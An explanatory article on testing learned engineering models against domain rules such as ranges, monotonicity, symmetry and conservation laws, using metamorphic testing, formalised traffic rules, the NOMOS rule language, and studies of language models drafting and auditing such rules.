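# Domain Rules as Test Oracles for Learned Models in Safety-Critical Engineering

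## Test oracles and why learned models need them

Domain-rule testing checks a learned model, a program whose input-output behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. It is useful when nobody knows the correct output for most of the model's inputs, because engineers usually still know something about that output. For example, water that enters a pipe has to leave it or stay inside, and a heavier aircraft needs a longer runway, all else being equal. A *domain rule* states such knowledge from physics, engineering or clinical practice in a form a program can check. The tester runs the model on many inputs and looks for outputs that break a rule.

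Many of these models are *surrogates*, which replace a slower physical simulation or solver. Some surrogates compute generator settings for a power grid, and others compute the flow of air or water around an obstacle. Other models learn from recordings of the real system. These include models of aircraft systems that engineers use to assess a design, models that estimate ground shaking for earthquake hazard maps, clinical models that estimate a patient's risk, and driving models that turn camera images into a steering angle.

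### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and a way to decide whether the output is acceptable. Software engineers call the second a *test oracle*. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that draws on 694 publications. In 1981 Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output. His examples, as quoted on software tester Michael Bolton's blog, DevelopSense, were tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results, and informal descriptions of the design and its requirements.

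For many programs, none of these exists or is practical to use. This is the *oracle problem*. Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable". People write them to find answers they don't already have, such as the drag of a new wing shape. But Weyuker observed that a tester can often be certain a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton's example is the cosine, which always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that returns 4.2 for cos(72) must be wrong.

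Barr and colleagues formalise this by comparing a practical oracle D with a ground-truth oracle G that always judges correctly. D is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a), where a is the behaviour under test). D is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). The range check on the cosine is complete, since no correct value falls outside the range, but it is not sound, because it accepts any wrong value between −1 and 1. If an oracle is complete, any output it rejects must be wrong.

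### Checking one output against another

A range check catches only gross errors. Comparing two outputs of the same program can catch much smaller ones. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the sine function. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say whether that is right, but anyone who remembers that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x can run the program again on π − 12 and check that the two outputs match.

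Suppose the second run returns −0.5293. The two outputs should be equal, and they differ by far more than rounding can explain, so at least one is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing the true sine of 12, but can't tell which output is wrong. Testers call the first run the *source test case*, the second the *follow-up test case*, and the rule that links their outputs a *metamorphic relation*. If both runs had returned −0.5365, the program would have passed, but so would a program that returns zero for every input.

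Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) named the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. Programmers had already used identities to check numerical software, a practice that Segura and colleagues trace to earlier work on numerical programs and fault tolerance. The 1998 report extended it to relations of any kind, including inequalities. Inequalities matter in engineering because much expert knowledge concerns the direction of a change and not its size. Testers normally set aside tests that find no errors, but Chen and colleagues used each one to build new tests, assuming that the program still contained an error.

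One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can feasibly confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, and if the route passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total. Chen and colleagues planted a fault in the line that updates distances. On a small network, the faulty program returned a plausible path of length 34 from c to a. Querying the reverse route and each of the two parts of the path exposed the fault. These checks came from the mathematics of networks, not from the program's code, so the idea also applies to programs that nobody can read.

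### Why the problem is acute for learned models

Conventional software normally starts from some description, however poor, of what the program should do, whereas a learned model starts from examples. In machine learning the data is the oracle, as Seca (2021) puts it in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, but the data does not always represent the problem correctly. Developers keep some of the data out of training and measure the model's average error on it, called the *held-out error*. This tests the model against real answers, but only under conditions like those in the data. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, warns that test data usually does not fully represent future data.

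In *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, a collaboration between Polytechnique Montréal and the aircraft manufacturer Bombardier, Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022) start from the requirement that an aircraft system model be correct across all foreseeable operating conditions. Otherwise, errors surface late, in production or in flight tests. They argue that measurements can replace a specification only if there is evidence that the data matches the operating conditions. Without that evidence, a network that fits a finite set of recorded flights is not guaranteed to be correct for a flight unlike them.

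Averaging can also hide large errors in rare conditions. Suppose a held-out set contains 10,000 records, ten of them from severe icing, and the model's error on those ten is twenty times its error elsewhere. They raise the overall average by only about 2 per cent, which a developer would hardly notice. Dangerous conditions tend to be rare in the data because they seldom occur and operators avoid them, so the held-out error is least informative about the conditions that matter most to engineers.

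Even on familiar ground, a model can have a low average error and still miss some structure of the problem. In *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined a neural network that predicts the flow around a cylinder. Its median relative error over one time step was 2.16 per cent. When they mirrored the input, however, the output deviated strongly from the mirror image of the original prediction. They do not count this as a proven defect, because the conditions for exact mirror symmetry held only approximately in their set-up. Still, the result shows that a small average error does not limit how far a model may stray from such a relation. Li and colleagues therefore call held-out testing "necessary but incomplete".

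A condition missing from a learned model's training data is untested, and the model may handle it well or badly. The best evidence on this comes from weather forecasting, and it is mixed. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains why one would expect trouble: a relation learned from a few decades of weather need not hold in weather that never occurred in those decades, whereas a physics-based model solves equations that do not change at the limits of the historical record. An earlier assessment compared three learned models with a leading physics-based forecast on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and concluded that learned models have a structural limit there. However, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that newer models, which forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities, did better than the physics-based ensemble on record heat over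 land and missed far fewer of the record events. The paper grants that limits on extrapolation may still exist, but they did not make these forecasts worse.

### Full oracles, second models and partial oracles

Weather forecasters could check whether the forecasts were right because the thermometer readings arrived a few days later. A measurement of the real system is a *full oracle* because it can show that an output is right as well as wrong, within the accuracy of the instrument. The ranking of individual weather models still depended partly on which set of observations was treated as the truth. An engineer who tests a power grid model under a combination of outages that has never happened has no measurements to compare with its output.

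A trusted solver is the other common full oracle. Reference programs give precise verdicts, but many projects have none, as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) points out. A surrogate does have a reference solver, but the surrogate is meant to avoid the computation of running it. Testers can still run the solver on a sample of inputs. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) uses a reference solver to re-solve both the source and the follow-up input, which confirms that the relation between them holds before testers attribute a violation to the learned model. A tester who has both solutions could compare the model with them directly, but the relation also checks whether the model treats two versions of the same problem alike.

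When there is no solver, a tester can compare results with those of a second program that does the same job. Davis and Weyuker called an independently written version a *pseudo-oracle*. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, and can be very weak for learned models, because models that learn from the same data can pick up the same error. Guerriero, in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, measured this effect on a network that reads handwritten digits, using two further networks and a majority vote as the oracle. The network misread about 4 per cent of the 20,000 test images, but the vote reported a failure rate of only 1.5 per cent. Some of the missed failures may be due to the set-up, which counted the tested network as right whenever all three networks disagreed.

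A domain rule works differently from a second model, because its authority comes from outside the data. It is a *partial oracle*: it can show some outputs to be wrong and cannot show any output to be right. Guerriero gives an example for a driving system: if the proximity alarm is on and the speed exceeds 0.1 km/h, the output is a failure. The rule is silent about the proper speed on an open road. It catches only a subset of failures, but if it is a true rule, it raises no false alarms. (Guerriero calls such an oracle incomplete, because it misses failures. In the vocabulary of Barr and colleagues the same oracle is complete and unsound, a trap for anyone who reads both.)

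The oracle's verdicts depend on the rule being true. One of the two rules that Guerriero wrote by hand for the digit experiment rejects any output of 5 or below for images in the group "5 and above". As printed, it would fail the network for correctly reading a 5. This may be only a misprint, but a program that checks rules cannot detect such an error.

Ben Braiek and colleagues ask system experts for relations that must hold between the inputs and the output, such as that the output must rise when one input rises and another falls. The expert only needs to know which way the output moves, not calculate it. Other rules concern conservation, symmetry or design limits. The same approach applies to power-grid models. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) argues that when a change to the input has a known effect on the correct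 answer, a broken relation can reveal a defect without a reference solution. Domain rules that compare outputs are called metamorphic relations, while others, such as the proximity-alarm rule, check a single output.

### Software bugs and mismatches with expert knowledge

A violation can come from a bug in the software or from a correctly implemented model that has learned something an expert knows to be false. Seca, following earlier work on classifiers, distinguishes *necessary* properties, which an algorithm must have if its code is correct, from *expected* properties, which its users assume it has.

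A clear example of a necessary property is that a flow model's predictions should not depend on how the points in its mesh are numbered. A mesh is the set of points at which the model predicts the flow, and the order in which the file lists them has no physical meaning. The model that Li and colleagues tested is designed to make no use of that order, so if renumbering the points changed its predicted velocities, some part of the code would be at fault. The model passed this check to machine precision. By contrast, an aircraft-system model whose output falls where the experts' rule requires it to rise can be wrong even if its code is correct. The error is in the fitted relation, perhaps because of noise or a gap in the recordings, and has to be fixed in the data or the training. Zhang and colleagues use "bug" for faults in the data, the learning program and the software library beneath it,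 so both cases may count as bugs in their usage. The two are still worth separating because different people have to fix them.

Seca connects necessary properties with *verification* and expected properties with *validation*. Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its purpose. A model of a physical system serves its purpose if its outputs match the real system closely enough for the intended use. A surrogate that reproduces its solver faithfully can still fail validation if the solver misrepresents the physical system. Both words have other meanings in related fields. In machine learning, "validation data" is the data developers use to tune a model's settings. In weather forecasting, "verification" means comparing forecasts with observations, and computer scientists often reserve the word for a mathematical proof that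 a property holds for every input in some region.

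## Writing expert knowledge as rules a program can check

A program cannot check expert knowledge such as "more heat makes hotter water" until the tester specifies which input to change and by how much, which inputs to hold fixed, which output to read, and how to compare the results. Most domain rules belong to one of six families, which differ in how many times the tester must run the model for one check and in which quantities the model must make available.

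In the table, f is the learned model, x an input and f(x) the output. T is a change to the input, and S is the matching change to the output. R is the *residual* of an equation, the difference between its two sides. A and B are conditions that are true or false. G means "always", and F[0,5] means "at some moment in the next five seconds".

| Family | Formula | Engineering example | Runs per check | What the model must expose |
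|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range or threshold | a(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ b(x) | Pressure in a pipe stays below the design pressure | 1 | The limited quantity |
| Directional | x′ᵢ > xᵢ, other inputs equal ⇒ f(x′) ≥ f(x) | A heavier aircraft needs at least as long a runway | 2 | The output to compare |
| Invariance or symmetry | f(Tx) = S f(x) | Mirroring the obstacle and the inflow mirrors the flow | 2 | Everything that S acts on |
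| Conservation or balance | R(x, f(x)) = 0 | Power generated equals power used plus losses | Usually 1 | Every term of the balance |
| Compound (if-then) | A(x, f(x)) ⇒ B(x, f(x)) | If a breaker is open, its line carries no current | 1 | Every quantity in A and B |
| Temporal | G(A ⇒ F[0,5] B) | After a low-pressure alarm, the pump starts within five seconds | One whole simulated episode | A time-stamped record of the signals |

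The number of runs needed to check a rule can depend on how the developers built the model. A patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within five. *Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, uses this directional rule as its medical example. If one model returns the risk for every year at once, the tester can check the rule with a single run. If the developers trained a separate model for each time span, the tester has to run all of them, and nothing in the training ensures that their predictions follow the rule.

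An invariance rule must specify which transformations it permits. *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026) lists nine constraints on models that predict how an elastic material responds to deformation. One is Ψ(QF) = Ψ(F), where Ψ is the stored energy, F is a matrix that describes the deformation and Q is any rotation. Under this rule, rotating a stretched specimen stores no extra energy. A similar-looking rule, Ψ(FQᵀ) = Ψ(F), applies to rotating the material before it is stretched. For rubber, which behaves alike in all directions, this rule holds for every rotation. For skin, whose fibres mostly run one way, it holds only for rotations about the fibres and for reflections that map the fibres onto themselves. A tester who applied the rubber version to a model of skin would report violations in a correct model.

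Checking a balance rule sometimes takes many runs of the model. An elastic material has to give back all the energy that went into deforming it, so Tacke and colleagues take the model through a closed loop of deformations, add up the work step by step and check that the total is zero. This requires the stress at every step. Comparing the work with the change in stored energy also requires the model to output the energy. Another of their constraints, on the stability of the material, concerns the second derivatives of the energy, which a tester without access to the model's code would have to estimate from many runs with nearby inputs.

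Compound rules take little compute to check, and there can be many of them. ROAD-R is a set of 243 such rules for labelling objects in driving videos, including one that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six video models against the set. Each model scores 41 possible labels and returns those whose score exceeds a threshold. Whatever the threshold, at least 89 per cent of predictions broke at least one rule, and so described something impossible. The failure rate for a typical single rule may be far lower, because breaking any of the 243 counts as a failure.

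### A worked example: the heated pipe

In this invented example, a learned model predicts the temperature of water leaving a heated pipe from the inlet temperature, the flow and the heater power. The flow is steady, the water does not boil and the pipe loses no heat. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes 4,180 joules. For an inlet temperature of 20 °C, a flow of 0.5 kg/s and a power of 41.8 kW, the model predicts 40.6 °C.

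| Rule | Extra run | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range: the outlet is no colder than the inlet and stays below 100 °C | None | 20 ≤ 40.6 < 100 | Pass |
| Directional: more power does not lower the outlet temperature | 46.0 kW gives 41.1 °C | 41.1 ≥ 40.6 | Pass |
| Invariance: doubling both flow and power leaves the outlet temperature unchanged, within 0.4 °C | 1.0 kg/s and 83.6 kW give 40.7 °C | The outputs differ by 0.1 °C | Pass |
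| Balance: the heat the water gains equals the heater power, within 2 per cent | None | 0.5 × 4,180 × 20.6 = 43,054 W, against 41,800 W: 3 per cent too much | Fail |

The four checks took three runs. The model passed the directional rule even though its prediction rose by only 0.5 °C, when the extra 4.2 kW should have warmed the water by another 2 °C. It passed the invariance rule because it made nearly the same error twice. Only the balance, which gives the correct answer of 40.0 °C, exposed the error.

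The balance is so powerful here because it determines the answer completely when no heat is lost, but nobody would need a learned model for such a pipe. If the pipe loses an unknown amount of heat, the balance gives only the inequality that the water cannot gain more heat than the heater supplies. The prediction of 40.6 °C also breaks this rule, but a prediction of 39 °C would pass even if it were wrong.

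### Where rules come from

*What does AI need to know to drive*, by Grundt, Rakow and colleagues, studies knowledge that developers build into a driving model, but its first two steps apply equally to rules for testing. Domain experts and data scientists first identify what is relevant, such as the friction of different road surfaces in different weather, and then someone formalises it. Traffic rules and court decisions take a lot of work to formalise, while physics and mathematics often take little because they are already in the form of equations.

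Rules derived from first principles are also the most certain. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies the source of the relations as the perennial weakness of metamorphic testing, because testers guess them, mine them from data or crowd-source them, and so cannot be sure they are true. Optimisation is an exception because its theory supplies provably valid relations. For example, raising the limit on how much power a line may carry cannot increase the lowest possible cost of running the grid, because every schedule that was allowed before is still allowed.

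Design documents supply limits on pressure, temperature, load and speed, which become range rules. Standards can supply test situations as well as rules. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates the dangerous driving situations in an international standard into temporal logic, a notation for describing what happens over time. Rules that a driver must obey mostly use "always", whereas descriptions of a disturbance, such as another car cutting in, mostly use "eventually" and "until".

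Much of the rest is in engineers' heads, and few engineers keep it as a list. One way to draw it out is to turn each family of rules into a question about a concrete case:

- What reading would make you suspect the instrument?
- If this input goes up and nothing else changes, which way does the output go?
- What could I change without affecting the result?
- What goes in here, and where must it come out?
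- Which two readings can never occur together?
- After this event, what has to happen, and how soon?

The answers need a second round of questions about whether a healthy system could ever break each rule. This is because a metamorphic relation has to be a *necessary* condition of correctness, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) defines it. "More heat makes hotter water" fails this test because once the water boils, extra heat makes steam and the temperature stays the same. The weaker rule "more heat never makes colder water" passes. Even a rule that passes is only a candidate until someone has screened it against data or a trusted solver.

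Giunchiglia and colleagues argue for writing the rules down before anyone collects data, and revising them as development reveals new facts. In their driving example, the human-made labels used to train the six video models broke some of the rules, for instance by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing. With the rules already written, a check of the labels would have found these errors before anyone trained a model on them.

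### Making a vague rule exact: the safe following distance

German road traffic law requires a distance to the vehicle ahead that is "generally, large enough" to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly, as translated in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff observe in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, on which many national laws rest, does not clearly define how large a safe distance is either. Although a court can apply such rules as written, a program needs a numerical distance to check them.

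Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, get there in four steps. They extract the rule from statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They restate it in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can still check it. They define the *predicates* it needs, which are statements that are true or false of given vehicles at a given moment. Finally they combine the predicates into a formula. For the following distance, the second step adds an exception that the statute does not spell out: if another car cuts in and takes up the gap, the driver has a fixed time to restore it. With shortened names, the formula is:

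G( same_lane(ego, other) ∧ ahead(other, ego) ∧ ¬recent_cut_in(other, ego) ⇒ safe_distance(ego, other) )

Here "ego" is the vehicle under test, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". At every moment, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds, the gap must exceed the safe distance. The time limit makes this *metric* temporal logic, which attaches intervals to words such as "always" and "once". The safe distance itself comes from the physics of braking:

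d = v²ₑ / (2bₑ) − v²ₒ / (2bₒ) + vₑ t

Here vₑ and vₒ are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the other vehicle, bₑ and bₒ are their maximum braking decelerations, and t is the ego vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance, the second is the other vehicle's, and the third is how far the ego vehicle travels before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues set bₑ to 10.0 m/s², bₒ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 s, a reaction time meant for an automated car. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45.0 − 42.9 + 9.0 = 11.1 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 32.1 metres. The meaning of "large enough" therefore depends mostly on the reaction time, so anyone who reads a test report needs to know its value.

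Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most from German motorways, against traffic rules. Even by a lenient standard, only 62.92 per cent kept a safe distance, 77.92 per cent kept to the speed limit, and 36.56 per cent obeyed every rule in the evaluation. A model trained to imitate such recordings would learn to follow too closely, and its held-out error would not reveal this, because the drivers in the held-out data do the same.

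Every vehicle passed the rule about leaving an emergency lane open in congestion, but only because the situation never arose in the recordings. An if-then rule holds automatically whenever its condition is false, so a tester has to record how often the condition was true as well as how often the rule held.

The word "generally" is harder to define than the distance, because no list of exceptions is sure to be complete. The workshop paper on the German rule therefore uses two formulas. One is true only if the vehicle certainly complies, and the other is true only if it certainly violates the rule. Cases that satisfy neither, such as some moments when traffic starts to move again, stay undecided because the rule's text does not settle them, and a person can review them.

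Once a rule is exact, others can reuse it. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the same rule and distance formula to check a language model's driving decisions. The tester needs a simulator or a recording to run such a check on any driving model, because the rule depends on the position, speed and lane of every nearby vehicle over time. The output of a model that predicts only a steering angle does not include this information.

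### NOMOS, a language for rules over several runs

Writing a separate test program for each rule is tedious and error-prone. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces NOMOS, a small language for stating rules, which a translator turns into test programs. NOMOS is designed for *k-safety properties*, which are rules that take k runs of the model to check. For example, "A person with no income should not get a loan" takes one run to check, and "If a person gets a loan, they should still get it with a higher income" takes two.

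A NOMOS rule has three parts. Lines that begin with "requires" state what must be true of the inputs, a block of ordinary Python code runs the model, and lines that begin with "ensures" state what must be true of the outputs. The directional rule for the invented pipe would look like this, if input number 2 is the heater power in kilowatts and the heater can deliver at most 60:

```
input a;
var p := getFeat(a, 2);
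var q := p + randInt(1, 5);
var b := setFeat(a, 2, q);
requires q <= 60;
output ta;
output tb;
{
    ta = predict(a)
    tb = predict(b)
}
ensures ta <= tb;
```

The generated program picks an input, raises the power by a random amount, and discards the pair if the new power is too high. Otherwise, it runs the model on both inputs and records a violation if the second temperature is lower than the first. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the work, reports that the generated programs in the case studies were 5.2 to 6.3 times as long as the rules.

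Because the middle part is ordinary code, a rule can involve many runs. In one example, a learned controller lands a spacecraft on the moon in a computer game. Lowering the ground gives the controller more time, so it should land successfully at least as often. The game has random elements, so one check takes 20 runs, ten with the original ground and ten with the lowered ground. The rule pairs these runs, uses the same random numbers for both runs in a pair, and compares the number of successful landings at each ground height.

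Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models they trained on six datasets. They ran 5,000 tests per property and repeated the procedure ten times with different random choices. The last column gives the average number of distinct failing tests, summed over all the properties for that model.

| Task (dataset) | Model | Accuracy | Properties violated | Failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
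| Risk of re-offending (COMPAS) | Neural network | 74% | 7 of 12 | 960.0 |
| Risk of re-offending (COMPAS) | Decision tree | 72% | 6 of 12 | 294.8 |
| Credit risk (GermanCredit) | Neural network | 78% | 6 of 10 | 295.2 |
| Credit risk (GermanCredit) | Decision tree | 70% | 6 of 10 | 286.9 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Neural network | 97% | 1 of 1 | 22.4 |
| Spoken commands (SpeechCommand) | Neural network | 84% | 1 of 1 | 14.2 |
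| Hotel reviews (HotelReview) | Neural network | 82% | 4 of 4 | 3,288.0 |
| Moon landing (LunarLander) | Learned controller | Average reward 175 | 2 of 2 | 3,459.0 |

At least one model violated 24 of the 30 properties. Most are directional rules. For example, a longer criminal record should not lower the predicted risk of re-offending, and adding complaints to a hotel review should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. For digits, a model that classifies a blurred image correctly should also classify the sharp one correctly. These rules are a sensible user's expectations, not laws of nature, so violating one carries less weight than violating an energy balance.

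The six properties that survived are less reassuring than they look, because Christakis and colleagues found that for four of them, the input in question almost never affected the models' output. Similarly, a model whose output doesn't depend on heater power would pass every directional rule about heater power. A second rule can detect such a model by requiring the output to change by some minimum amount when the heater power changes.

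The thesis's breakdown of failures by property shows how much a rule's wording can affect the number of failures found. "More misdemeanours should not lower the risk" and "fewer misdemeanours should not raise it" are the same statement about pairs of people, but on the neural network the first wording produced an average of 619.7 failing tests and the second only 4.0. This is probably because both tests start from real records, and adding offences produces long records that are rare in the data, while removing them produces more common ones. The moon-landing rules are also mirror images, and lowering the ground produced 124.5 failures, while raising it produced 3,334.5. A directional rule is therefore worth writing both ways.

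Enişer later added a walking robot, which brought the count to 26 violated properties out of 32. Enişer also reported that 5,000 tests took a few seconds for a decision tree, 5 to 20 minutes for most neural networks, up to 2.5 hours for the moon lander and up to 13 hours for the robot. For the networks other than the game controllers, 93 to 99 per cent of the time went into running the model, so the number of runs per check largely determines how long a rule takes to check.

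### Language models as drafters and auditors

NOMOS automates the step from a formal rule to a test. Several groups have tried to automate the earlier step, from ordinary language to a formal rule. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules about solid white lines, drawn from German court decisions, into Prolog, a logic programming language. When the prompt contained nineteen worked examples, the model got 12 of the 20 right. When the examples and the rule were first rewritten in simplified, more regular English, it got 11. It got 15 with a prompt that had no examples but made it list who may do what and describe the traffic scene before writing any code.

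With only twenty rules, a lead of three is weak evidence that the structured prompt is better, and that prompt failed on two rules that the simplified-English version got right. The errors are more informative. In one rule the model wrote "and" where the text meant "or". All three methods failed to capture the logic of a rule that forbids drivers to begin overtaking in a lane too narrow to do so without crossing the line. For vague terms, the model tended to invent a predicate such as "safe_distance" without defining what distance is safe, which Maierhofer and colleagues needed a formula and several parameters to do. It also lost the timing in rules such as "stop until the light turns green", partly because Prolog has no built-in representation of time.

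Errors also occur with a different target language. TR2MTL, an earlier system based on GPT-4, translated traffic rules into metric temporal logic with an accuracy of 72.91 per cent, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). At these rates, about a quarter of the drafts are wrong, though both systems use models that are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

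One remedy is to have the translation system request help when its confidence is low. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) lets the user choose a success rate for translating instructions into temporal logic, and uses 200 examples with known answers to set the confidence level below which the system requests help. For targets of 95, 97 and 99 per cent, the measured rates were 94.44, 96.77 and 99.24 per cent, and the system requested help in fewer than 0.4 per cent of cases. The test instructions were of the same kind as the 200 examples, so an engineer who moves to a different type of plant would need new examples.

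A language model is a poor substitute for an expert in reviewing its own rules. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), human experts and a GPT model both graded metamorphic relations that ChatGPT had proposed for several programs. They agreed that the relations for a group of conventional programs were complete, but the experts gave lower marks for correctness than the GPT model did. The experts judged one relation for a regression program, about shifting the data, only partly correct.

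Tacke and colleagues measured how well a language model checks another model against existing human-written rules. One language model, the Creator, wrote the code of a small neural network for an elastic material. A second, the Inspector, read the code and judged whether it met the nine physical constraints. Separate numerical tests of each constraint on many deformations served as the reference. These tests can miss a violation, but only rounding error can make them report a false one, so the pass rates below are more likely too high than too low.

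| Share of approved models that passed all numerical checks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Creator alone | 90% | 47% |
| With Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| With Inspector that may call the numerical checks | 93% | 83% |

The gain from the Inspector is modest for Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic. Each set-up produced about 120 approved models (ten runs on each of four materials, with three rounds per run), so a rise from 90 to 95 per cent is about six models and could be chance. The gain is larger for Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but four in ten of the models its Inspector approved still broke a constraint.

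The Inspectors also erred in opposite directions. Of the models that the Opus Inspector rejected, 97 per cent were sound. Tacke and colleagues regard this as caution, which is reasonable when a false alarm only triggers another round of automatic revision. If an engineer had to investigate each alarm by hand, almost all of that work would be wasted. The Kimi Inspector rejected models less readily, and 63 per cent of its rejections were justified.

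When the Inspectors could call the numerical checks, they were instructed to do so only if they were uncertain. Opus mostly called one or two, and in a few cases it was confidently wrong about a constraint it had not checked. Tacke and colleagues restricted the use of checks because they wanted to measure what the language models understood by themselves. An engineer doesn't need to measure this and can run all nine checks on every model they test.

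## Setting where a rule applies and how much deviation counts

A rule that is generally true can still raise a false alarm if it lacks a condition on when it applies. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, give the example of a program that adds two numbers. Multiplying both numbers by the same constant greater than one should make the sum larger. They tried 100 random pairs of digits, and the rule held for 99 of them. The program was correct, but the rule failed when both digits were zero because the sum stayed at zero.

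The *valid domain* of a rule is the set of inputs and conditions for which it is true of the real system. Finding it takes engineering knowledge. One model that Ben Braiek and colleagues tested predicts the skin temperature of a wing that hot air keeps free of ice. When the anti-icing system is on, hotter air at the wing root must warm the skin. When the system is off, no hot air flows, so its temperature has no effect. They therefore wrote a separate set of rules for each state. They wrote no rule for the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that add lift at low speed, because their effect depends on exactly where the temperature sensor is. They also restricted the test inputs to combinations of altitude, airspeed and outside temperature that the aircraft can meet in service.

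A program can propose a rule's valid domain from test results, but this is risky with a learned model. *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023), by the same group as the adding example, describes a method that searches for patterns in the inputs that break a rule. For a program that computes the kurtosis statistic, one rule failed on 52 per cent of the inputs, which suggests that the rule needs a constraint. If a learned model is wrong whenever the flow is low, the test log looks the same as if the rule did not apply at low flow, and the program would propose excluding the inputs that expose the error. Patterns in the log can help engineers decide where to look, but the reason for excluding an input has to come from the real system.

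The calculation that measures the deviation can also cause false alarms. It may use noisy sensor readings or approximate a continuous flow by values at a few thousand points. If the tolerance is smaller than the calculation's error, even a perfect output will fail.

### Four conditions for admitting a rule

Li and colleagues, whose learned flow model served as an example earlier, screen every candidate rule before they run it. They admit a rule only if it meets four conditions:

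1. It has a basis in physics or in the software, such as a governing equation or a property of the file format.
2. The change to the input satisfies the rule's preconditions.
3. The boundaries keep their physical meaning after the change, and the tester can map the new output back onto the old one for comparison.
4. The tolerance is larger than the *numerical floor*, which is the deviation that the measuring calculation reports even for a correct output.

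A candidate rule that meets all four conditions becomes an executable test. If conditions 2 and 3 hold only approximately, Li and colleagues keep the rule as a stress test and do not count its failures as proven defects. They defer a rule if nobody can yet show that condition 4 holds, and reject the rest.

For every rule that they keep, they fill in a card. For mirror symmetry in a channel, the main entries would be:

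| Entry | Mirror rule |
|---|---|
| Basis | The flow equations favour neither side of the channel |
| Input case | A velocity field on a mesh with labelled inlet, outlet and walls |
| Change to the input | Replace y by −y and reverse the sign of the sideways velocity |
| Preconditions | Every mesh point has a mirror partner of the same type |
| Boundaries | Inlet, outlet, walls and obstacle keep their roles |
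| Output mapping | Mirror the second prediction back before comparing |
| Measure | Size of the difference, relative to the size of the prediction |
| Tolerance and its source | 10⁻⁶, to allow for rounding |
| Exclusions | Meshes on which mirroring would swap boundaries of different kinds |
| Meaning of a violation | The model lacks the symmetry, or the rule does not apply here |

The source of a tolerance is easy to leave out of the record, and it matters most when a result falls close to the limit. A tester who writes down the tolerance and the reason for it before the run can't quietly loosen it afterwards.

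### Six verdicts

A tester who can only record "pass" or "fail" has to record a misapplied rule as one or the other. Li and colleagues use six verdicts. The examples here apply them to the invented heated pipe and the rule that more heater power never makes the water colder.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The rule holds within the tolerance | More power, warmer water |
| Fail | The model breaks the rule inside its valid domain | More power, water 3 °C colder |
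| Skip | A precondition is missing | The pipe is empty |
| Outside the rule's domain | The change produced a case that the rule does not cover | The extra power makes the water boil |
| Numerical tolerance issue | The deviation is too small to tell from measuring error | The water is 0.1 °C colder, and the model rounds to 0.1 °C |
| Inconclusive | The evidence is insufficient | The log of the second run is incomplete |

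Most of these verdicts depend on the size of the violation, as a multiple of the tolerance or floor, and the distance of the test case from the valid domain. A violation counts against the model only if it is large and the test case lies inside the domain or very close to it. If the case is far outside the domain, the result is not evidence about the model, however large the deviation.

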